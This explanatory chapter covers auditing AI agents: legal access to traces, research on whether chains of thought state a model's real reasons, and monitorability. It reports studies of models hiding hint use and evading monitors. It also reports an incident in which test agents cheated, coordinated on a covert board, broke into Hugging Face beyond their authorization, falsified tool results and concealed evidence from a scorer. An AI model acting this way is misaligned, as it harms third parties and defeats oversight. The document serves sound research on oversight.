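The ticket buyer probably couldn't use this part of the GDPR, because losing £31 is unlikely to count as a significant effect. The right to a copy of their personal data might help them more. If they lived in the EU and asked the travel service for all the data it held about them, that right would cover their original request and, plausibly, the messages in which agents discussed their journey. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam paper were the candidate's personal data, because they contained the examiner's assessment of the candidate. An agent's written reasoning about what a customer wants seems similar, though a court might see a difference between assessing a person and choosing a train.

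The Court of Justice has also considered logs. In *Pankki S* (2023), a bank customer in Finland wanted to know who had looked at his data. The court held that he could learn when staff had consulted it and for what purpose, but wasn't generally entitled to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions. By analogy, a user might be able to learn when an agent opened their file and why the company had it do so.

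Even a generous reading of these cases gives the user only parts of a trace. The right covers information about that person, not the agents' general instructions, the developer's code or other customers' data. The organization can withhold material if disclosing it would infringe other people's rights, including trade secrets, but it can't refuse the whole request for this reason. The GDPR doesn't require companies to keep logs so that someone can audit them later, and it tends to discourage this because companies must not keep personal data for longer than they need it.

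If the travel service built its agents on OpenAI's service, it would hold the orchestrator's message only in encrypted form and couldn't read it. The GDPR requires companies that process data on another's behalf to help answer access requests, so the travel service could ask OpenAI to decrypt the message. It is uncertain whether OpenAI would have to do so, and a customer seeking a £31 refund has little reason to go to court over it.

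None of these laws gives an ordinary user a general right to an agent's trace. A person affected by an important decision can get an explanation, and anyone can ask for their personal data in whatever records exist. If the travel service had stored its messages in plain text, the ticket buyer could use a request for their data to get entries 1 and 2, compare them, and find the missing word. If the service had kept no text, it could lawfully reply that it had nothing to send.

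## Experiments on whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Even if the travel service gave the ticket buyer every agent's full chain of thought, the buyer would still have to decide whether the reasons in it were the real ones. Researchers have been testing this since 2023, usually by giving a model a reason to choose a particular answer and checking whether its chain of thought mentions that reason. Models often leave it out, though less often when they can't do the task without writing down the steps.

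### The hint test

Normally nobody knows why a model gave its answer, so there is nothing to compare its stated reasons with. The hint test gets around this by adding a cause that the researcher controls. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a professor believes the answer is C.
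3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases mention the hint.

*Faithfulness rate* = (switches to the hinted option where the reasoning mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

Suppose a model correctly answers 100 questions with four options each, and 30 of its answers change when researchers add hints. It switches to the hinted option 24 times and to each of the other two wrong options 3 times. If it mentions the hint in 9 of the 24 cases, its faithfulness rate is 9/24, or 37.5%. But models can answer differently from one run to the next, so some of the 24 switches may be coincidences. The switches to the other wrong options suggest that about three of them are. Without those three, the rate would be 9/21, or about 43%.

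Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. With 498 questions and five kinds of written hint, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another model, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these cases, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models, and it also depended on the hint:

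| What the hint claims | Switches | Reasoning acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

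The low figure for the model's own earlier answer is a concern with agents because much of an agent's context is its own earlier output.

Young also searched for words that would reveal the hint, such as "professor" or "grader". By this rough measure, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement. That is a strong conclusion, because there is little reason to discuss sources in a short answer to a multiple-choice question. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

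### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these features changed models' answers without appearing in the models' explanations.

The same year, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the reasoning itself. If a model really uses its written steps, changing them should change its answer. They tried four edits on a model of 175 billion parameters:

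| Edit | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | Whether the model would have given the same answer anyway | The reasoning changed the answer over 60% of the time on algebra problems, but under 10% on three sets of science questions |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The same | A similar pattern |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | Whether extra text helps just by giving the model more room to compute | No gain in accuracy |
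| Reword the reasoning | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information | Similar accuracy |

In one algebra problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67% instead of 7.2%. The written calculation clearly affected the answer. On the science questions, the model usually gave the same answer without the reasoning, so the text may have been a justification for an answer it had already reached. Larger models relied less on their written steps in most of the tasks.

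These models had no special training to reason at length. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that such training may help. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found less encouraging results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, when hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The researchers also found that when training rewarded models for using hints, the models used them more but mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

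DeepSeek-R1 has thus scored 39%, 59% and, in Young's test, 74.8%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement may explain the gap with Anthropic's figure. The choice of judge also matters, since a second judging method raised Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A single percentage is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a model, and comparisons within a study are safer than those between studies.

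Newer models still have this problem. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. They put a wrong answer in the question's metadata as a hint. They then measured how often a model gave the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer without any hint. The result was positive for every model, from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5.

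They also looked at OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. After an early stage, it often described the conflict openly, in one case writing, "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After the next stage, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others, it followed hints less often, but the share of hidden cases rose from 43% to 57%. It tended to rework its derivation until it reached the hinted answer, then present the result as its own. Such a derivation would especially mislead an auditor because it looks like an independent check of the answer. This is one family of models, so other training methods may have different effects.

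### What the hint test can miss

A model that doesn't mention a hint hasn't necessarily given a false account of its reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the test assumes a model's internal computation can be converted into a complete step-by-step account. Any readable account has to leave something out, and a correct derivation that omits the hint may still describe part of the computation. This is a fair objection to calling the whole text unfaithful, but it is less useful to an auditor who only wants to know whether the hint changed the answer.

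The test also leaves out most of the data, because models in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* kept their correct answers despite misleading hints in 67% to 76% of cases. Many models failed to mention the hint in these cases too. If the hint had no effect, the model had nothing to disclose, but a reader who wants to know what the model considered would still have an incomplete record.

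Models can also give unfaithful reasoning when no hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For instance, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, giving a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the whole reason for its answer. Reasoning models did better than others on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

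### When the model has to write down its steps

All of these results come from tasks in which a model can use the hint without writing anything. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so it has to use the text for any reasoning that takes more, and a reader may be able to see that reasoning there.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this argument in 2025. As Dhoot and colleagues describe it, they compared simple hints with hints that required a calculation. A calculated hint might give the answer's position as (X + D) mod 4, where X is 23, D is 3 and option A counts as 0. The sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which points to option C. The Gemini models in the study couldn't reliably do this calculation without writing it out. They often followed simple hints without disclosing them. They followed calculated hints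 little more often than chance would predict, and when they did, they often showed the calculation.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a larger test the same year, described in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It used maths problems that each model had failed ten times out of ten. The answers were whole numbers and the problems weren't multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase.

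Among 21,272 runs with clues too complex for a model to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. Even those three may have been labelling errors.

This depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In METR's illustration, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamed about multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful in the relaxed sense because the model shows the whole calculation, even though it gives a false source for it. Under the stricter definition, which requires the model to mention the clue, models weren't reliably faithful even with complex clues.

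METR then tested whether a reader could tell that a model had used a clue. The reader was OpenAI's model o3, which was given the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. o3 did almost as well when the clue was simple and the other model hadn't acknowledged it. A reader can therefore detect an influence that the chain of thought doesn't mention, for instance when the calculation doesn't support the answer.

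Even so, a detector this good would raise many false alarms if the behaviour were rare. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a hidden clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others, so only one flag in five would be correct. METR had to use an unusual prompt to make models use the clues reliably, and tested only three models, all since replaced.

In more recent experiments by Dhoot and colleagues, hidden use of hints fell close to the chance level for most of the eleven models when the hints had to be calculated, and to 5 points above it for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed such hints but almost always showed the calculation. The experiment can't determine whether a model ignores a hint because it can't work it out or because writing out the steps makes it less likely to use the hint.

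Models also differ in when they need to write out their steps. One hint required the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4. On multiplication hints like this, being able to write out the steps raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. So even if one model has to write out its steps to do a task, another may be able to do the same task without writing them.

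Models usually wrote out the steps even when they didn't need to. The rate of hidden following never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and hint in that part of the study. This helps people who read the text today, but further training could remove the habit without making the model less capable.

The argument from difficulty applies poorly to the lost word in the ticket example, because leaving out "refundable" takes no calculation, and neither does favouring the cheapest fare. A plan to sabotage a project and avoid detection probably takes many steps, so it would be harder to carry out without writing something revealing. Reading a chain of thought is therefore more likely to expose a complicated scheme than a small bias or slip, but most users need to find the small biases and slips.

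### Monitorability and GPT-6 Astra

Companies mainly read chains of thought to catch dangerous behaviour. They do not need a complete account of the model's reasons for this, as long as the text contains enough for a monitor to detect the behaviour. Researchers call this property monitorability. In 2025 a large group of them, including several from OpenAI, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, the paper argued that reading models' reasoning was valuable but "fragile".

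It is fragile because several things have to go right at once. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five:

- The model needs written reasoning for complex tasks.
- People can read the text.
- The text reflects the computation.
- The monitor notices harmful behaviour in it.
- The text reveals something that the model's actions alone would not.

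OpenAI tests the last of these by giving monitors different amounts of information. One monitor sees only the model's actions, another sees only its chain of thought, and a third sees everything. For example, if the first monitor caught 60% of harmful runs and the third caught 85%, access to the reasoning would have added 25 percentage points. Most users of hosted models see the actions at most, so this gain also roughly measures what they lose when a company withholds the reasoning.

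Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish similar comparisons, according to Davies and Bearman, but the companies use different tasks and measures. Nobody can yet rank their models from these reports, and outsiders mostly can't repeat the tests.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring in tests.

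These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what it can do under pressure. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside text that seems unrelated. It suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This suggestion fits the results on simple and calculated hints.

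However, models can do a growing range of tasks with little written reasoning. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's finding that the set of tasks Astra can complete with no chain of thought "is greatly expanded". Press reports suggested that Astra's design lets it do more reasoning before it writes anything, but OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. Google DeepMind described its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, as "more challenging" to monitor than earlier ones, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. If this continues, a chain of thought will reveal less about each new model, even if nobody trains the model to hide anything.

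OpenAI says it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. It released Astra anyway, with monitoring of all external use that involves tools.

### Measuring what happens inside

Researchers can instead measure the computation directly and compare it with the model's account. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the total, another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools.

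That method does give 95, so a reader who checked the explanation would find nothing wrong with it. The model presumably learned how people explain addition separately from how to add. It wrote this explanation after giving its answer. If a model writes out the carrying before it answers, each digit becomes part of the input for the next step, so the text is more likely to affect the result.

Tracing a computation in this way takes specialists a lot of work, even for a two-digit sum. It takes less work to train a small program, called a probe, to recognize a pattern in the model's internal activity. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) used probes to look for reasoning that a model had written to justify an answer it already had. To collect examples, the researchers took questions the model had got wrong and added the sentence "I think the answer is…, but I'm not sure",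 filled in with the correct answer. They kept the cases in which the model then switched to that answer without mentioning the suggestion. They removed the suggestion before running the probe, so the probe couldn't rely on those words.

A reliable probe could flag passages that look like justifications written after the fact, but it wouldn't show the real reasons. Probes also need access to the model's internal activity, which researchers have for open-weight models but users of hosted products lack.

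Users can test an influence from the outside. Someone who mentioned a favourite supplier and was then recommended it could ask again in several new conversations, with and without the remark. If the model recommends that supplier more often with the remark, the remark probably played a part, whatever reasons the model gives. But the user has to suspect the right influence first.

### Influence between agents

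The same approach suits a multi-agent system because agents influence one another through messages. Suppose the orchestrator tells the search agent that the user cares mainly about price. Nobody can tell from that message alone why the orchestrator wrote it, but it can change the search agent's choice whether or not it reflects the orchestrator's reasoning.

An auditor can therefore test the message without knowing the reason behind it. In an invented test, the search agent picks the £31 fare in 16 of 20 reruns with the sentence and in 4 of 20 without it, so the sentence raises the chance of the wrong choice by about 60 percentage points. The auditor could then apply the hint test to the 16 runs. If the search agent's reasoning mentions the sentence in only 5 of them, someone who relied on the reasoning alone would usually miss the sentence's influence.

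Agents may be especially likely to leave out influences that don't come directly from the user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each model also received information about the user's views, worded identically whether it appeared in the user's message or in a tool result. Some versions stated the user's preference directly, while others gave material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it.

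The researchers counted how often the model wrote that it was tailoring its answer to the user's views when the answer matched them. This is a stricter measure than whether the reasoning mentioned the information. All 15 models wrote this less often when the information came from a tool, with a gap ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also wrote it less often when they had to infer the preference.

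An answer that follows the preference without any such statement is a case of unverbalized adoption:

*Unverbalized adoption* = (share of answers that follow the preference) × (1 − share of those that state the tailoring)

If half of a model's answers follow the preference and it admits the tailoring in 60% of those, the rate of unadmitted tailoring is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers.

Instructions helped only partly. Asking models to name the source of relevant information narrowed the gap between how open they were about tool results and about user messages in seven of the 15 models. In some cases, the gap narrowed because models became less open about the user's message rather than more open about the tool result. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

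The study used single models with a tool call the researchers had written in advance, so it didn't test messages between agents. But in many systems, one agent receives another's work as a tool result, so the same weakness may well apply. If an agent's reasoning doesn't mention a message it received, an auditor should still be cautious about ruling that message out as a cause.

### Agents that take the other side's role

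A reader can spot some failures in the agents' messages without seeing their private reasoning. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had a customer agent negotiate with a seller agent over hotel rooms, cars or business supplies. Each agent had its own goals and tools, and only messages passed between them. Across more than 2,500 conversations, agents often dropped their roles and began to talk like their partners. In one case, the customer's agent started offering a package as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted.

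The rate ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the type of deal. It was 32.8% of conversations for reasoning models and 37.7% for other models, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. A language model identified the cases, and it agreed with human reviewers on about 91% of a sample of 150.

A log that records only whether the task succeeded would not reveal echoing. About 93% of the conversations ended in a deal, and Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only among those, so such a log would show a success in every case they counted. The customer might have a room, but on worse terms than an agent that kept to its role would have obtained.

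Echoing began on average between the seventh and eighth turns, so a user who checked only the opening messages would usually have missed it. The researchers suspect that an agent's instructions lose influence as the conversation grows, but they didn't examine the models' internal activity to check. Explicitly telling the customer's agent that it wasn't responsible for the hotel's success didn't eliminate echoing.

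Changing the message format so that each agent had to state its role with every message worked better, and echoing fell to 9%. The researchers tested this only on OpenAI and Anthropic models, not on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest rates without the change. Even so, they found a way to reduce echoing without asking the agents why they echoed.

### Messages without words

A reader can notice an agent speaking for the wrong side only because the agents use words. Agents can instead exchange vectors, the long lists of numbers into which models convert text. In *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (2023), Pham and colleagues had models debate this way. At each step, a model passed on an average of the vectors for all the tokens it was considering, weighted by how likely each one was, instead of picking one token. This gave the recipient information about the alternatives that a single token would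 have left out.

Single models can also reason in vectors. Davies and Bearman cite several research models that do some or all of their reasoning in internal states, without writing text. No company has confirmed using such a design in a leading model, but Davies and Bearman point out that gains in speed and capability give companies a reason to try it.

A log could store every vector, but a person couldn't read them. Software could look up the word closest to each vector, though this would discard the extra information that made the exchange useful. An auditor could replace one agent's vectors with those from another run and see whether the outcome changed. But the buyer of the £31 ticket couldn't compare the orchestrator's message with the original request and see that "refundable" was missing. Nor could an auditor restore the word by typing it.

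## The Hugging Face incident: an audit with full transcripts

The experiments on hints used short, researcher-designed tasks. In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers studied the reasoning of agents that had broken into another company's systems. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chain of thought, which no user and few customers receive. Their investigation is the best available test of what auditors can establish from agents' private reasoning and messages.

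### What the agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a target program in a prescribed way and bring back a "flag", data proving it had got in. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken that way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some of the agents trying to cheat discovered that they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages.

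Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. OpenAI confirms in its technical report on the incident that the agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded private code. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

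The attack grew out of a misunderstanding. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they got the flag. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents spent days trying to get past it and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how it worked.

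### Six days and 1.2 million entries

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board, with 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files that the agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. The other source was the transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning.

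Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if they had averaged only one million, or roughly 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours for each and more than 30 working years for all of them. The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading.

These analysis agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to warn humans or to tamper with records. For each section, one agent listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read selected passages themselves, but for three of the searches they had little time to read even the write-ups from the final visit.

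### Linking messages to their writers and readers

Messages on the board usually began with a label for their type and included the name the agent had chosen for itself, but the rest could be cryptic. The first message ended with "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", which makes sense only alongside the reasoning of the agent that posted it. That agent had concluded that its task was impossible because the target program discarded the output of the flaw the agent was supposed to exploit.

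To trace a message, an analysis agent searched the transcripts for the tool call that had posted it. The investigators could then read what the writer had been trying to do, and look in other transcripts for agents that had read the message and responded. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, with a fuller set of transcripts, they learned it was an agent's name.

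For a broader picture, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the five most important messages written and the ten most important messages read in each section of a transcript. Matching the two lists produced a database showing who wrote each message, who read it and in what context. The model also scored each reading from 1 to 5 for how much the message changed what the reader did. The database contained about 110,000 messages, more than the agents had sent, probably largely because it included messages they tried and failed to post.

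The links revealed chains of delegation that would be hard to see in the messages alone. One agent gave out about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work from it, sometimes through other agents. Yet it was not among the main coordinators of the attack. The search for a way into Hugging Face seems to have started with a different agent, which asked the board on 9 July for help getting a restricted dataset.

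It is still hard to name one agent that caused the attack, and there may be no single decisive error of the kind that benchmarks of failed runs test for. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, so stopping any one of them would probably have made little difference. Even the agent that founded the board may not have been essential, because other agents in the same test had started a smaller board five hours earlier.

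A counterfactual rerun could have tested some of this, for instance by removing an influential message to see whether its readers still joined. But OpenAI had shut down the internal model and locked it away, so the investigators, who had the agents' private reasoning, couldn't do reruns as AGDebugger's users could. Their influence scores are a model's judgement of what a message's reader did next, and don't measure what the reader would have done without the message.

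The order of events also took some work to establish, because the transcripts recorded no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. If an agent saw the time *t*₀, then took *n* steps before it saw the time *t*₁, they estimated the time of step *k* as:

*t* = *t*₀ + (*k*/*n*) × (*t*₁ − *t*₀)

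They checked the method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is a poor measure of accuracy in the long gaps between clusters, where errors are likely to be larger.

### Estimating what was missing

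On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much of the activity the transcripts covered, they drew 100 random messages from the board, leaving out files, and tried to trace each one to its writer. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three.

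OpenAI searched more carefully and found six of the fifteen. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' messages about the attack, even though OpenAI had chosen those transcripts for their connection to it.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts it had found with a simple search for the board's address. The investigators already had some of these, and the combined set came to about 1,300. They used it to trace another sample of 100 messages. They matched 93 to the exact action that had posted them and six to an agent but not to an action, and found no writer for one. The report's detailed breakdown lists seven messages traced only to an agent, which would make the total 101.

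The investigators found the writers of 99 out of 100 sampled messages, which suggests that the dataset includes nearly every agent that posted much. They found the exact action for only 93, which suggests that some of those agents' transcripts have gaps. The 95% confidence intervals are about 94.5% to almost 100% for the writers and about 86% to 97% for the actions. The investigators' estimates, "well over 95%" and "a bit over 90%", are close to what the sample supports, though the first is slightly too firm if it rests on the sample alone.

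This test has the advantage that an analysis agent's most likely mistake, overlooking a match, makes the dataset look less complete than it is. The test can't detect an agent that read the board without posting, or a conversation that took place elsewhere. The same agents also exchanged messages in other parts of the package service and on outside websites, though the investigators believe these messages were a small minority.

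Most transcripts were missing small pieces. Some of the agents' computers had reset during the run, which erased recent entries, and some transcripts ended before the agent stopped. A large group of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. The investigators don't know why, or whether those agents would eventually have found a way to cheat.

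About 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified tool results. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. With agents this capable, an auditor can't fully trust even tool results without a copy stored where the agents can't reach it, like the separate ledger that Dai and colleagues kept.

### What the private reasoning added

Someone who saw only the messages and commands might have concluded that the agents were stealing answers, because they downloaded private datasets about cybersecurity tests. OpenAI describes a similar motive, writing that the agents thought Hugging Face might host solutions and other material relevant to their tasks.

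The agents' reasoning suggests that most of them were more interested in the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
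| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agents had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might have wanted another agent's record to learn how the scorer worked.

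The agents' behaviour supports the emphasis on the scorer. They already knew how to produce the flags, so if they had only wanted the right answer, they could have submitted it and stopped. They didn't because they held a mistaken belief about the scorer, which appears in both their messages and their reasoning.

For some conclusions, the agents' reasoning was almost the only evidence. One agent wrote to itself, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Many others recognized that the attack was outside their task, and most of them continued. Another agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. From the board alone, it would have looked as if that agent had never noticed the attack.

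The investigators also searched for agents that had considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, but none did. Because these agents never sent a warning, the message board couldn't show that they had considered it. The reasoning also helped to establish whom the agents were trying to deceive. When they wrote about altering their own records, they were concerned with the automatic scorer and seldom mentioned hiding anything from people.

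A stated reason may still not be the real one, as the hint experiments found. The agents' main plans were more likely to appear in the text because their projects took many steps, but a general tendency to go along with other agents might not appear there. One OpenAI researcher said the agents had received some training in working together, which could explain why they treated strangers' messages as instructions. If so, that training may have influenced far more agents than the 25 whose reasoning mentioned an assignment. The investigators couldn't pursue this because the effects of training were outside their agreed scope.

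### The German wiki: messages without reasoning

The public archive collusion.wiki holds about 18,000 posts that another group of AI agents wrote on a little-used German wiki, mostly in June 2026. The archive's creators believe that these agents came from OpenAI but were not the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

The agents' task seems to have been a series of timed questions that required looking things up on the web. The agents had a long wait after the first question, then perhaps a minute to answer each of the others. Many agents received the same questions, so an agent that had already seen them could help the others prepare. The agents were apparently supposed to only read the web, but they found a way to post on the wiki and shared answers there.

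The creators of the archive had to infer much of what OpenAI could have told the METR and Redwood team directly:

| Question | Hugging Face investigation | Wiki archive |
|---|---|---|
| Which models were the agents using? | OpenAI identified them | Probably OpenAI's, judging by the agents' chosen names and internet addresses |
| What was their task? | The investigators had the instructions | Reconstructed from the posts |
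| Was it training or a test? | A test | Unknown |
| Why did they cooperate? | Reasons stated in the chain of thought | A best guess from the posts |
| Who can check the findings? | Only people with access to OpenAI's records | Anyone |

The posts show that the agents shared answers, but they are much weaker evidence of why an agent would spend time helping others. It might have expected something in return, followed another agent's instructions or wanted the group to do well. On the Hugging Face board, the investigators could look for each motive in the agents' reasoning, and they found that explicit trades were rare. The archive's creators acknowledge that the chain of thought would probably provide much more evidence about motives.

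One advantage of the archive over the transcripts is that the wiki's own software recorded the edits, so it doesn't depend on what OpenAI chose to save or release. The archive is not quite complete, since the wiki kept only edits above a certain length and a few deleted pages are lost. But other researchers can download the data and challenge the creators' account. For example, the agents stopped posting in large numbers on 22 June, a day after visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses first appeared. The creators think OpenAI probably intervened, and readers can check the dates and judge whether they are right.

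### Models as readers of very long records

Auditors need models to read records on the scale of the Hugging Face transcripts, but the investigators found GPT-5.6 Sol a poor substitute for a careful person. It made straightforward mistakes. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Together, the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings.

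A less obvious problem was that the analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen login details to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it a routine diagnostic. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because the other agents on the board had approved it.

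Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to a New York Times article on the investigation carried by The Indian Express. The model judge that accepted too many claims in coding agents' reports had a similar weakness, but this one may be harder to correct. A reader can check a claim such as "all tests pass" against the test results, whereas an agent's view that its behaviour was acceptable is spread across thousands of lines of reasoning that the reader has to absorb to understand what happened.

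GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but wrote that they were "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt saw no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time, but expects that to change with future models. Having another company's model do some of the reading would be a sensible precaution, though that model might be just as easily misled.

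These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. When an analysis agent claims that a certain agent posted a certain message, it can point to the tool call, and a person can check it in a minute. A finding that something was rare is much harder to check. Suppose an analysis agent notices a fraction *s* of the cases that exist:

*Estimated true number of cases* = (cases found) / *s*

If the search found five agents that had considered alerting a human and it detects half of such cases, the true number is about ten, still very few among 1,300. If it detects one in twenty, the true number is about 100. The investigators didn't measure this detection rate, *s*, and it can be very low. Their first search for deception missed the falsified tool results entirely. A later search found some but missed others, including those of the agent that had founded the board.

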